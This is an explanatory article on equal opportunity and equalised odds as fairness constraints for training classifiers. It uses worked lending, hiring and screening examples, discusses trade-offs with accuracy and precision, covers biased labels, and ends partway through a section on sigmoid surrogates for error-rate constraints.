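# Equal opportunity and equalised odds as constraints in training classifiers

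## What equal opportunity and equalised odds require of a classifier

Equal opportunity and equalised odds are two criteria for whether a classifier makes its mistakes evenly across protected groups, which are sets of people who share an attribute such as sex or race. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants to accept and those to reject. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named both criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A developer can test a finished model against the criteria, or impose them as constraints during training, which limits the search for an accurate model to those whose error rates roughly match between groups.

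### Scores, cut-offs and error rates

Most classifiers compute a score from the features of a case, such as an applicant's income and payment history, and then compare the score with a cut-off to make a decision. American credit scores, for example, run from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly set the cut-off for prime-rate loans at 620.

Every case also has a true label, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. In the lending example below, a positive is an applicant who would repay, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in the textbook chapter *Classification* that work on loan default often labels the bad outcome 1. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, label their loan example by whether the person defaulted. Under that labelling, a rule about positives applies to people who default, so it helps to check which outcome is labelled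 1 before comparing results.

Setting decisions against labels gives four outcomes. A true positive is a positive that the classifier accepts, and a false negative is a positive that it rejects. Among the negatives, a rejection is a true negative and an acceptance is a false positive. Two rates are enough to summarise the counts:

- true positive rate (TPR) = true positives ÷ all positives
- true negative rate (TNR) = true negatives ÷ all negatives

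The false negative rate is one minus the TPR, so equalising false negative rates also equalises true positive rates. Likewise, the false positive rate is one minus the TNR. The TPR is calculated over everyone who would repay, whether or not they got a loan. A lender's books instead show the share of borrowers who did repay, which neither equal opportunity nor equalised odds constrains.

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Of these applicants, 500 in group A and 200 in group B would repay.

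| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, accepted (true positives) | 400 | 120 |
| Would repay, rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 80 |
| Would not repay, rejected (true negatives) | 450 | 760 |
| Would not repay, accepted (false positives) | 50 | 40 |
| TPR | 400/500 = 0.80 | 120/200 = 0.60 |
| TNR | 450/500 = 0.90 | 760/800 = 0.95 |
| Acceptance rate | 450/1,000 = 0.45 | 160/1,000 = 0.16 |

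The gap in TPR is 0.20 and the gap in TNR is 0.05. Both arise because the model rejects a larger share of applicants in group B than in group A, both among those who would repay and among those who would not. Overall accuracy does not show either gap. The model is right about 850 applicants in group A and 880 in group B, so a lender who looked only at accuracy would think the model served group B better. Accuracy is high for group B because four-fifths of its applicants would not repay and the model rejects nearly all of those.

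### The two criteria

Equal opportunity means that the TPR is the same in every protected group. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and G for the applicant's group. Then equal opportunity is the equation

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

where the upright bar stands for "given that". The left-hand side is the probability that the model accepts an applicant, given that the applicant would repay and belongs to group A. The name fits the lending case: people who pay back their loans should have an equal opportunity of getting one in the first place. Hardt and colleagues deliberately leave open how the model treats people who would default.

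Equalised odds keeps that equation and adds a second one for the negatives:

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = B)

The original definition combines both conditions in one statement, that the decision is statistically independent of the group given the true label. If somebody already knows whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group does not help them predict the decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this property separation, and Agarwal and colleagues mention "balance for the positive class" as another name for equal opportunity.

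The invented lender fails both criteria. Accepting 40 more creditworthy applicants in group B would satisfy equal opportunity by raising that group's TPR to 0.80. Rejecting another 100 creditworthy applicants in group A would also satisfy it, by lowering that group's TPR to 0.60. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a classifier that accepts everyone, or no one, trivially meets equalised odds. Both criteria require rates to match across groups but don't set their level, so they make sense only as constraints when optimising a model for accuracy.

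Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) reached a closely related idea at the same time in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They called it disparate mistreatment, which occurs when a decision process has different misclassification rates for different groups. These rates can be measured over everybody, over the positives, over the negatives, or over the people who received a given decision. Equal false negative rates give equal opportunity, and equal false negative and false positive rates together give equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues proposed adjusting the trained model's cut-offs by group. Zafar and colleagues instead built the condition into training, so the lender does not need to know an applicant's group when making a decision.

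Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan justify comparing error rates by asking who is harmed by mistakes. In the lending example, a creditworthy applicant has a 40% chance of refusal in group B and a 20% chance in group A. The main objection, which they also give, is that when positives are more common in one group than in another, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing the rates to be equal means serving some group worse than the lender could. And if the labels reflect past injustice, matching error rates against those labels does no good.

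A further limit of both criteria is that they depend only on decisions, labels and groups, so different situations can produce the same statistics. Hardt and colleagues construct two such situations. In one, the best available score relies on a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only the applicant's wealth, which correlates with the attribute and also affects repayment. Most people would judge the two differently, yet no test based only on decisions, labels and groups can distinguish them. A gap between groups is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but it does not prove discrimination.

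### How demographic parity differs

Demographic parity ignores the true label and requires the same acceptance rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The invented lender misses demographic parity by 0.29, and a perfect model would miss it by slightly more. A lender who could foresee every repayment would accept 500 applicants in group A and 200 in group B. This satisfies equalised odds exactly, because the true positive and true negative rates are both 1 in each group, but the acceptance rates differ by 0.30. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, since a prediction that is always correct can hardly be discriminatory.

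Their other complaint, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had already made in 2012, is that demographic parity permits careless treatment of one group. Suppose the lender keeps its model for group A and picks 450 applicants from group B by lottery. The acceptance rates now match at 0.45, but only about 90 of the 200 creditworthy applicants in group B get a loan. Group B's TPR is therefore 0.45, compared with 0.80 in group A. The other 360 or so loans in group B go to people who will not repay.

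A line of arithmetic connects the criteria. In any group,

acceptance rate = (share of positives × TPR) + (share of negatives × (1 − TNR)).

If the lender's classifier had a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90 for both groups, it would accept 45% of group A and 24% of group B. When the groups differ in their share of positives, a classifier can meet both equalised odds and demographic parity only if its TPR equals its false positive rate. It then accepts good and bad applicants equally often, so it is useless for telling them apart.

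Hardt and colleagues also estimated how much profit a lender would lose under each criterion. They took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, split them into four racial groups, and chose the most profitable cut-offs that each criterion permits, for a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. Equal opportunity preserved 92.8% of the profit the lender could make without constraints, equalised odds 80.2%, and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds costs more than equal opportunity because the lender must then classify every group as poorly as the group for which the score works worst. Because these figures come from moving the cut-offs of one existing score, they are decent evidence of how the criteria rank in that market but weak evidence of how much profit a lender would lose by training a new model under either constraint.

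### Training as a constrained problem

A training loss measures how badly a model's scores fit the labels in the training data. The logistic loss, a common choice, treats the score as the probability p that an applicant would repay. An applicant's loss is −log p if they repaid and −log(1 − p) if they did not. For an applicant who repaid, the loss is 0.11 if p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The training loss L(θ) is the average of these individual losses over all training cases, where θ stands for the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers.

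Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little, and each step moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a toy model has a single parameter θ and the loss (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the slope is −6, so with η = 0.1 the first step moves θ to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the second step moves θ to 1.08, and further steps approach the minimum at 3. With a learning rate above 1, each step would overshoot the minimum by more than the last. To lower any function, gradient descent needs a slope that shows which direction to move.

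Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through the whole training set, which is too slow to repeat at every step when the set is large. Practitioners instead use the average gradient over a minibatch, a small random sample of training cases. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) trained models under a fairness constraint while keeping people's protected attributes encrypted. They used minibatches of 64 on data sets of up to 65,536 people, so one pass through the largest set yields 1,024 steps instead of one. Because the sampling is random, the minibatch gradient matches the exact gradient on average, though any single step is noisy.

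With these pieces in place, training under equalised odds becomes a constrained problem:

minimise L(θ) subject to |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ δ and |TNR_A − TNR_B| ≤ δ

The tolerance δ is the largest gap the constraint allows. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition on the TPR. With δ = 0.05, the invented lender's model just meets the condition on the TNR but exceeds the tolerance on the TPR by 0.15. Each absolute value is shorthand for two inequalities, one for each direction of the gap, and Zafar and colleagues write out both in their constraints. A tolerance of zero is rarely realistic. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, note that exact parity generally conflicts with accuracy and that no method can guarantee it on finite data.

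The formula above compares two groups directly, but published versions often use a different comparison, partly to handle more than two groups. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's rate with the rate over everybody. The invented lender accepts 520 of 700 creditworthy applicants in all, a TPR of 0.74, so group A is 0.06 above the overall rate and group B is 0.14 below it. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, constrain average losses instead of rates and compare each group with the unweighted average over groups. Applied to the TPRs, that comparison would put both groups 0.10 from the average. The lender would meet a tolerance of 0.15 on either of these comparisons but not on the direct one, where the gap is 0.20, so a published tolerance is hard to interpret without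 knowing which comparison it limits.

Gradient descent alone cannot enforce such conditions. Because the rates are ratios of counts, they also need a surrogate, a function with a useful gradient that replaces them during training. Developers have three main ways to handle the constraint. A penalty adds a measure of the gap, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the training loss, and gradient descent lowers the sum. A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on the constraint that rises during training while the model violates the constraint and falls when the model satisfies it with room to spare (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025, *Position*). Projection replaces the parameters that a gradient step produces with the nearest parameters that satisfy the constraint.

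## Deciding which rates to equalise and how closely

Before training, a developer must decide which rates the constraint covers, whether to compare them by subtraction or division, how large a gap to allow, and whether the model may use a person's group when making a decision. These choices depend on who is harmed by a mistake, so optimisation cannot determine them.

### True positives, true negatives or both

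In lending there is a good case for equalising only the TPR. A wrong refusal denies a creditworthy applicant a loan, while the cost of a wrong acceptance falls largely on the lender. In the credit-score study, equal opportunity also cost the lender less profit than equalised odds. However, Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that under equal opportunity, people who will default get loans more easily if they belong to a minority. These loans may not benefit them, since defaulting leaves a borrower with debts and a damaged credit record. A lender that worries about steering bad loans towards one group therefore has a reason to equalise the TNR too.

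In hiring, the case for equalising both true and false positive rates is stronger when the number of vacancies is fixed. A suitable candidate who is turned down loses a job, and the employer pays for an unsuitable hire, but when vacancies are fixed, each unsuitable hire also takes a place from a suitable candidate.

In medical screening, a positive is a patient who has the disease, and acceptance means referral for further tests. Equalised odds fits well when both mistakes hurt the patient, because a missed case delays treatment and a false alarm can send a healthy person for a biopsy. If the follow-up is only a cheap and harmless blood test, missed cases matter far more, and equalising the TPR alone is reasonable.

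Equalising the TNR alone makes sense when being selected is the harm. If a lender freezes the accounts that a fraud model flags, the people to protect are honest customers, who are the negatives. The same applies to a model that labels default as 1. Its TNR is the share of creditworthy applicants it clears, so equal TNR in that model is the same requirement as equal TPR in the lending example.

Published names can also mislead, so the formula is a safer guide to which rates a paper equalises. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines equal opportunity for any number of classes as requiring that, for each true label, the share of correct decisions be the same across groups. With two labels, this means equalising both the TPR and the TNR, which is equalised odds.

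### A difference or a ratio

The invented lender's TPRs of 0.80 and 0.60 differ by 0.20, and their ratio is 0.75. American employment practice also uses a ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule compares acceptance rates among all applicants, so it is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity. Courts have questioned the 80% threshold as arbitrary.

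When rates are low, a limit on their ratio works better than a limit on their difference. Suppose an employer with few vacancies hires 10% of the suitable candidates in one group and 5% in the other. The difference is only 0.05, which many tolerances would allow, yet suitable candidates in the second group are half as likely to be hired. A minimum ratio of 0.8 would require the second group's rate to be at least 8%.

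When TPRs are close to 1, their ratio can hide a large relative difference in miss rates. A screening model that finds 98% of cases in one group and 96% in the other has a TPR ratio of 0.98, but it misses 2% of cases in the first group and 4% in the second, so the ratio of its miss rates is 0.5. Using a difference avoids this ambiguity because the gap between the groups is 0.02 for both TPRs and miss rates.

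A limit on the ratio of two rates can be rewritten as a limit on a weighted difference. For example, TPR_B ≥ 0.8 × TPR_A is the same as TPR_B − 0.8 × TPR_A ≥ 0. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, used this kind of rewriting to express both ratio and difference measures as weighted sums of error rates. The weights for a ratio change whenever the developer changes the required ratio, whereas those for a difference stay the same whatever the tolerance. This makes a difference slightly more convenient in training, but that is a poor reason to choose it for hiring with few vacancies.

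### The tolerance

A tolerance is easier to judge when converted into numbers of applicants. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the TPR, group B's 200 creditworthy applicants may receive up to 10 fewer loans than they would at group A's rate. The same tolerance on the TNR corresponds to 40 of group B's 800 other applicants. A developer can set a different tolerance for each rate.

*The cost of fairness in classification*, a 2017 preprint by Menon and Williamson, describes how tightening the tolerance affects the accuracy of the best possible rule, one that knows every applicant's true chance of repaying. A tolerance wider than the gap this rule already has does not reduce accuracy. Below that point, a stricter tolerance can never improve accuracy. If the gap is measured as a difference, the loss of accuracy is also convex, meaning that each further cut in the gap loses at least as much accuracy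 as an equal cut before it. Narrowing the gap from 0.20 to 0.15 therefore loses no more accuracy than narrowing it from 0.05 to zero, and usually less. A trained model only approximates the best rule, so its own curve may be bumpier, but the result is a good reason to plot accuracy against several tolerances before insisting on zero. Small groups are another reason for caution about insisting on zero, because chance alone can move their measured rates by several points.

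The right tolerance may also change after deployment. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give the example of a company that sets a limit to match current guidelines and then faces stricter ones a few months later. If the company built the limit into training, it has to retrain, which may be too expensive for a large model. Adjusting thresholds after training avoids this but often reduces accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi train features so that later adjustment loses less accuracy, but they developed and tested this method only for demographic parity. A developer who imposes equalised odds in training and expects the rules to tighten would do well to train versions at more than one tolerance.

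### What the best rule looks like when the model sees the group

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, η. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with η above a cut-off α, which depends on the relative cost of making a bad loan and missing a good one. If the two cost the same, α is 0.5. For the lender in the credit-score study, whose break-even point is 82%, α is 0.82.

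Menon and Williamson worked out how equal opportunity changes this rule, and Song and colleagues restate the result as their Theorem 9. When the model can see the group, the best rule accepts an applicant if

η(x,a) − α − (λ/π) × η(x,a) × ((a + 1)/2 − ᾱ) > 0

Here x stands for the applicant's features and a for the group, with a = 1 for group A and a = −1 for group B, so (a + 1)/2 is 1 in group A and 0 in group B. The overall share of positives is π. The weight λ controls how strongly the rule favours a smaller gap, and ᾱ sets the balance between the two groups in the fairness measure. Solving for η gives one cut-off per group:

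- group A: α ÷ (1 − (λ/π)(1 − ᾱ))
- group B: α ÷ (1 + (λ/π)ᾱ)

With α = 0.5, ᾱ = 0.5 and λ/π = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in group A and 0.5/1.2 ≈ 0.417 in group B. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying therefore gets a loan in group B but not in group A. At λ = 0, both cut-offs are 0.5. In practice, the developer starts at λ = 0 and raises it until the gap is within the tolerance.

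If the measure is a plain difference in TPR, ᾱ has to equal group A's share of all the positives, so it is 0.5 only when the two groups have equally many creditworthy applicants. The invented lender has 700 creditworthy applicants, 500 of them in group A, so ᾱ is about 0.71. The same λ/π then gives cut-offs of about 0.56 for group A and 0.39 for group B. Group B's cut-off moves further because accepting one more creditworthy applicant raises its TPR by 1/200, compared with 1/500 in group A.

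The adjustment multiplies η because accepting an applicant changes the TPR only if they would repay. Under demographic parity every acceptance counts equally, so the corresponding rule shifts the cut-off by a fixed amount instead. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues also found that the best classifier under equal opportunity applies a cut-off to the true probabilities that depends on the group.

Equalised odds is harder to meet this way, because the developer has to match two rates by adjusting one cut-off per group. Hardt and colleagues solve this with a randomised classifier that has two cut-offs in a group. It rejects everyone below the lower one, accepts everyone above the upper one and draws lots in between. Suppose the strict cut-off gives a TPR of 0.60 and a TNR of 0.95, and the lenient one gives 0.90 and 0.65. Applying each to a random half of the applicants gives a TPR of 0.75 and a TNR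 of 0.80. Mixing cut-offs lets the lender lower its performance in the group it predicts well until both rates match those of the other group. Some applicants then get a decision by lottery, which a bank or a hospital may find hard to defend.

### Hiding the group when the model predicts

Developers need group data during training to measure the gap, but they can withhold it at prediction. The formula then replaces (a + 1)/2 with the probability that a creditworthy applicant with those features belongs to group A. In the worked case, the cut-off is about 0.60 for an applicant with a probability of 0.9 and about 0.43 for one with a probability of 0.1. The rule still depends on group membership, now estimated from the applicant's features, so a member of group B who resembles group A faces the higher cut-off.

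Hiding group membership from a classifier can never improve the best achievable balance between accuracy and equal rates, because any rule that doesn't use the group is still available when the group is known. Hiding it also doesn't equalise the rates by itself. In the credit-score study, a single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. The arguments for hiding the group are mostly legal and political, and they matter most in lending and hiring. Doctors routinely take sex and age into account, and a different cut-off for women may simply reflect a difference in biology.

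In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and Regulation B generally forbids lenders to consider race or sex in a credit decision. Lawyers still dispute whether developers may use data on these traits if they do so only in training. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, which cover neutral practices with unequal effects, but left the statutes unchanged. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the federal employment guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In the EU, the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, including credit-scoring and hiring tools, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission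 does not extend to applying different cut-offs to different ethnic groups.

### Why accepting everyone, or no one, meets equalised odds

A lender that accepts everyone has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0 in both groups. A lender that accepts no one has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1 in both, and a lottery that accepts 30% of applicants has a TPR of 0.30 and a TNR of 0.70 in both. These rates cannot differ by group because none of the decisions depends on any information about the applicant.

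Some classifier always satisfies the constraint, even with a tolerance of zero, and Zhang and colleagues rely on this to guarantee that their optimisation problem has a solution. But a classifier can satisfy the constraint and still be useless. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that refers nobody is 95% accurate and satisfies the constraint too. A developer who minimises the plain error rate under a tight tolerance may get something close to that model. Weighting missed cases more heavily than false alarms makes this less likely, as does setting a minimum TPR for every group. At the very least, developers should report each group's rates alongside the gaps between them.

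### The conflict with equal precision

Precision is the share of accepted applicants who turn out to be positives, which for a lender means the share of borrowers who repay. Equalised odds generally prevents precision from being equal across groups, even though many people would expect equal precision from a fair model.

Suppose the invented lender improves its model until the TPR is 0.80 and the TNR is 0.90 in both groups:

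| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would not repay | 500 | 800 |
| Accepted, would repay | 400 | 160 |
| Accepted, would not repay | 50 | 80 |
| Precision | 400/450 = 0.89 | 160/240 = 0.67 |

One in nine borrowers in group A defaults, against one in three in group B. The reason is clearest in terms of odds:

odds of repaying among borrowers = odds of repaying among applicants × TPR ÷ (1 − TNR)

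Equalised odds fixes the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate at 0.80/0.10 = 8 for both groups. The odds of being a positive are 1 to 1 among applicants in group A and 1 to 4 in group B, so among borrowers they are 8 to 1 and 2 to 1. If the groups have different shares of positives, their precisions must also differ, unless the model accepts no negatives or no positives.

In 2017, in work on scores that predict reoffending, Alexandra Chouldechova showed that an imperfect classifier with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates when the groups differ in their share of positives. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar theorem for scores in 2016. They required the score to be calibrated, which means that among people in either group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are positives.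 They also required the average score of positives to be the same in both groups, and the average score of negatives to be the same in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of positives.

Equal opportunity leaves room for equal precision. If the TPR stays at 0.80 in both groups and group B's TNR rises to 0.975, the lender accepts 160 applicants in group B who would repay and 20 who would not. Precision is then 0.89 in both groups, and the TNRs differ by 0.075. *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, reached the corresponding conclusion for calibrated scores, which are compatible with only one equal-error constraint at a time. A lender that cares about default rates among its borrowers therefore has another reason to equalise only the TPR. But the example requires a more accurate model in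 group B, which the lender may not have.

### When the labels are biased

Measured error rates are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. In hiring, the label may be a manager's past rating. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Patients who screen negative seldom get the definitive test, so many missed cases go unrecorded. Hardt and colleagues warn that the measured outcome may be unreliable or biased.

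How much harm this does depends on the kind of bias, and equal opportunity can repair the damage from one kind. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied training data in which positives from a disadvantaged group are missing or wrongly labelled negative. One of their examples is a résumé-scoring system trained on a biased hiring manager's scores.

For example, an employer might have 600 candidates from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group is suitable, and the features identify exactly which half. The manager wrongly labels a random 60 of group B's 100 suitable candidates as unsuitable. Most of the suitable candidates in group B have a negative label, so an unconstrained model fits the labels best by rejecting everyone in the group.

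If the model rejects all of group B, that group's TPR is zero, so equal opportunity requires the model to reject all of group A as well. That produces 340 errors on the biased labels, 300 in group A and 40 in group B. The correct rule, which accepts every suitable candidate, produces only 60. It also satisfies the constraint, because the 40 candidates in group B who kept their positive label are a random sample of the suitable ones and the rule accepts them all, making the measured TPR 1 in both groups. Training on biased labels under equal opportunity therefore finds the correct rule.

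Equalised odds excludes the correct rule. That rule accepts 60 of the 160 group B candidates labelled negative, so its measured true negative rate is 0.625 in group B, compared with 1 in group A. If positives are missing from the data but the remaining labels are right, equal opportunity and equalised odds work equally well.

The general theorem allows for noise. Let r be group B's share of the population and e the error rate of the best rule. Let b₁ and b₀ be the shares of group B's positives and negatives that stay in the data, and v the share of the remaining positives that the labeller marks as negative. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

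(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)b₁(1 − 2v) − e·b₀] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)b₀ − e·b₁(1 − 2v)] > 0

If group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule errs in fewer than a third of cases, both inequalities hold unless every positive is missing or mislabelled. If the first inequality fails, the most accurate rule the constraint allows is to reject everyone, and if the second fails, it is to accept everyone. Sharma and Deshpande (*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, 2023) proved that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and extended the result to noise that varies from person to person.

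These results rest on strong assumptions. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data and equal shares of positives in the two groups, so the results do not apply to the invented lender. Most importantly, they assume that positives are mislabelled at random. If the manager marks down only candidates from certain schools, the candidates still labelled positive are no longer a random sample of the true positives, and the argument fails. The theorem is a good reason to prefer equal opportunity to equalised odds when a developer suspects that one group's positives are mislabelled, but it does not show that equal opportunity protects against bad labels in general.

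### When risk is spread differently within groups

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel raise a different objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so they can differ between groups even when the labels and scores are right and the lender holds everyone to the same standard.

The invented lender's original figures could have arisen in exactly this way. Suppose its score is accurate in both groups and it accepts anyone with at least an even chance of repaying:

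| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 450 people, 89% would repay | 160 people, 75% would repay |
| Below the cut-off | 550 people, 18% would repay | 840 people, 10% would repay |
| TPR | 400/500 = 0.80 | 120/200 = 0.60 |

The gap of 0.20 appears even though the lender applies one cut-off to everybody. To close it by approving another 40 creditworthy applicants in group B, the lender would have to approve about 420 people below the cut-off, about 380 of whom would default. The lender would make fewer mistakes by closing the gap through refusing about 113 applicants in group A, 100 of whom would have repaid. Training a model for accuracy under equal opportunity would tend to produce the second outcome, which helps nobody in group B.

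There are two good replies. First, the spread of scores depends on what the lender chooses to measure. With better data on group B, the model might distinguish the 80 creditworthy applicants below the cut-off from the other 760. Second, Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria shift the burden of poor prediction from the applicants to the lender, who can reduce it. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother to learn how to assess a small group. Equalised odds gives it a strong reason to learn, because the worst-predicted group then limits how accurately the lender can classify every other group.

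The other reply is that a common cut-off can conceal discrimination. A lender could deliberately ignore information that would identify good applicants in group B. Creditworthy people in that group would then be refused loans, even though the cut-off was the same for everyone. Comparing TPRs can expose this even when the score is accurate on average at every level and so passes a calibration check.

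Both replies assume better information exists. Some defaults follow from an illness or a lost job that no lender could foresee, and for those a constraint only changes who bears the mistakes. A developer who finds a gap should first test whether additional features narrow it. If they do, a tight tolerance gives the lender a reason to collect them. If they don't, a looser tolerance is easier to justify than refusing good applicants in one group to match the other group's error rate.

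## Replacing the error rates with functions that have a gradient

Developers train with surrogate functions because error rates have no usable gradient. Some surrogates follow the error rates more closely than others, and a model can meet a constraint on the surrogate while its actual error rates still differ widely between groups.

### Why a rate has no usable gradient

Let f(x) be an applicant's score minus the cut-off, so that the model accepts when f(x) is above zero. In a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, which means that the model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds an intercept b. The TPR is then an average of ones and zeros:

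TPR_A = mean, over the positives in group A, of 1[f(x) > 0]

The bracketed term equals 1 if the score is above the cut-off and 0 otherwise.

The invented lender accepts 120 of the 200 creditworthy applicants in group B. Suppose the highest-scoring of the 80 it rejects has f(x) = −0.02. Raising b by 0.01 changes every score but no decision, so the TPR stays at 0.600. Once b has risen by slightly more than 0.02, that applicant crosses the cut-off and the TPR jumps to 0.605. The TPR's slope is zero except at such jumps, where it is undefined. If a developer added the gap in TPR to the training loss, the gradient would not change, so the constraint would have no effect on training.

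Accuracy is also a count, so developers train on the logistic loss instead. A few researchers optimise the counts directly, using mixed-integer programming to search over discrete choices, but Song and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation and scales poorly to large data sets.

Most surrogates for the TPR gap have the same form:

surrogate gap = mean of g(f(x)) over positives in A − mean of g(f(x)) over positives in B

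If g is the step function above, this is the true gap, whereas a surrogate uses a sloped function for g. Averaging over negatives instead of positives gives a surrogate for the gap in false positive rates, which is the same size as the gap in true negative rates. Equalised odds constrains the classifier on both positives and negatives, so it needs a surrogate for each.

If the surrogate is convex (bowl-shaped) in the model's parameters, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. The logistic loss of a linear model is convex, and adding a convex penalty keeps it convex. The training problem for a neural network is not convex, whichever surrogate the developer picks.

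### Comparing mean scores

The simplest choice is g(r) = r. Donini, Oneto and colleagues took it in *Empirical Risk Minimization under Fairness Constraints* (2018), which limits the difference in mean score among positives:

|mean f(x) over positives in A − mean f(x) over positives in B| ≤ δ

For a linear model, the difference in average score between the two groups' positives is linear in the parameters. Its gradient with respect to w is the average features of group A's positives minus those of group B's, and this gradient stays constant during training. The constraint is therefore convex and takes little compute to enforce. It also suits projection, which a later section covers.

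Its weakness is that a mean says little about how many scores lie above zero. Suppose each group has four positives:

| | Scores of the positives | Mean score | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Group B | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The surrogate gap is zero, but the true gap is 0.50. In group A, one very high score offsets three rejections.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that the linear surrogate is also unaffected by the intercept b. Changing b shifts both means equally, leaving their difference unchanged. Adding 2 to every score in the example gives TPRs of 1 in group A and 0.75 in group B. The true gap changes from 0.50 in favour of B to 0.25 in favour of A, but the surrogate gap stays at zero. This is a serious flaw because the intercept is the most direct control over how many people a model accepts.

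The surrogate can understate or overstate the true gap. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, constructed two small data sets that show this for demographic parity. In one, the surrogate gap is 0 and the true gap is 0.25. In the other, the surrogate gap is 0.5 and the true gap is 0, so the constraint would rule out a classifier that already meets the criterion.

Donini and colleagues proved that the true gap is at most the surrogate gap plus an error term, which is small if the scores are close to +1 or −1 on average. Lohaus and colleagues object that this condition isn't convex, so training doesn't enforce it. A developer can only check it on a finished model, when measuring the true gap is just as easy.

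### Comparing only the mistakes

Zafar and colleagues, who proposed disparate mistreatment, wanted a constraint that depends on errors. They limited the covariance between a person's group and the signed distance from the cut-off, counting the distance only for people the model misclassifies. With two groups, a covariance is the same as a difference in means up to a constant, as Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) point out in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*. For the TPR, the constraint becomes

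|mean of min(0, f(x)) over positives in A − mean of min(0, f(x)) over positives in B| ≤ δ

An accepted positive contributes zero, and a rejected one contributes its negative score, so high scores can no longer offset rejections and the intercept matters again.

For a linear model this surrogate is neither convex nor concave, but it is a difference of two convex functions. Let u_A be the mean shortfall in group A, meaning the average of max(0, −f(x)) over its positives, and define u_B in the same way. Both are convex. The constraint is equivalent to

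u_B − u_A ≤ δ and u_A − u_B ≤ δ

and the subtracted term spoils the convexity of each inequality. Convex-concave programming deals with this by replacing the subtracted function with its tangent at the current parameters. The tangent of a convex function never lies above it, so the new constraint is convex and slightly stricter than the original. The developer solves that easier problem, draws new tangents at the solution, and repeats until the parameters settle. The method finds a local optimum, which need not be the best one. A developer can also run ordinary gradient descent on the surrogate, in which case only the rejected positives contribute to the gradient.

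This surrogate also fails on the example above. The shortfalls are 0, 1, 1 and 1 in group A and 3, 0, 0 and 0 in group B, so both means are 0.75 and the surrogate gap is zero. One applicant who misses by a wide margin counts as much as three who narrowly miss. Lohaus and colleagues plotted the demographic-parity version of this constraint for many linear classifiers on a toy data set. The surrogate followed the true gap more closely than the linear surrogate did, but still poorly.

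### Averaging a sigmoid

The sigmoid function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the cut-off. Replacing the step with σ gives

surrogate TPR_A = mean of σ(f(x)) over positives in A

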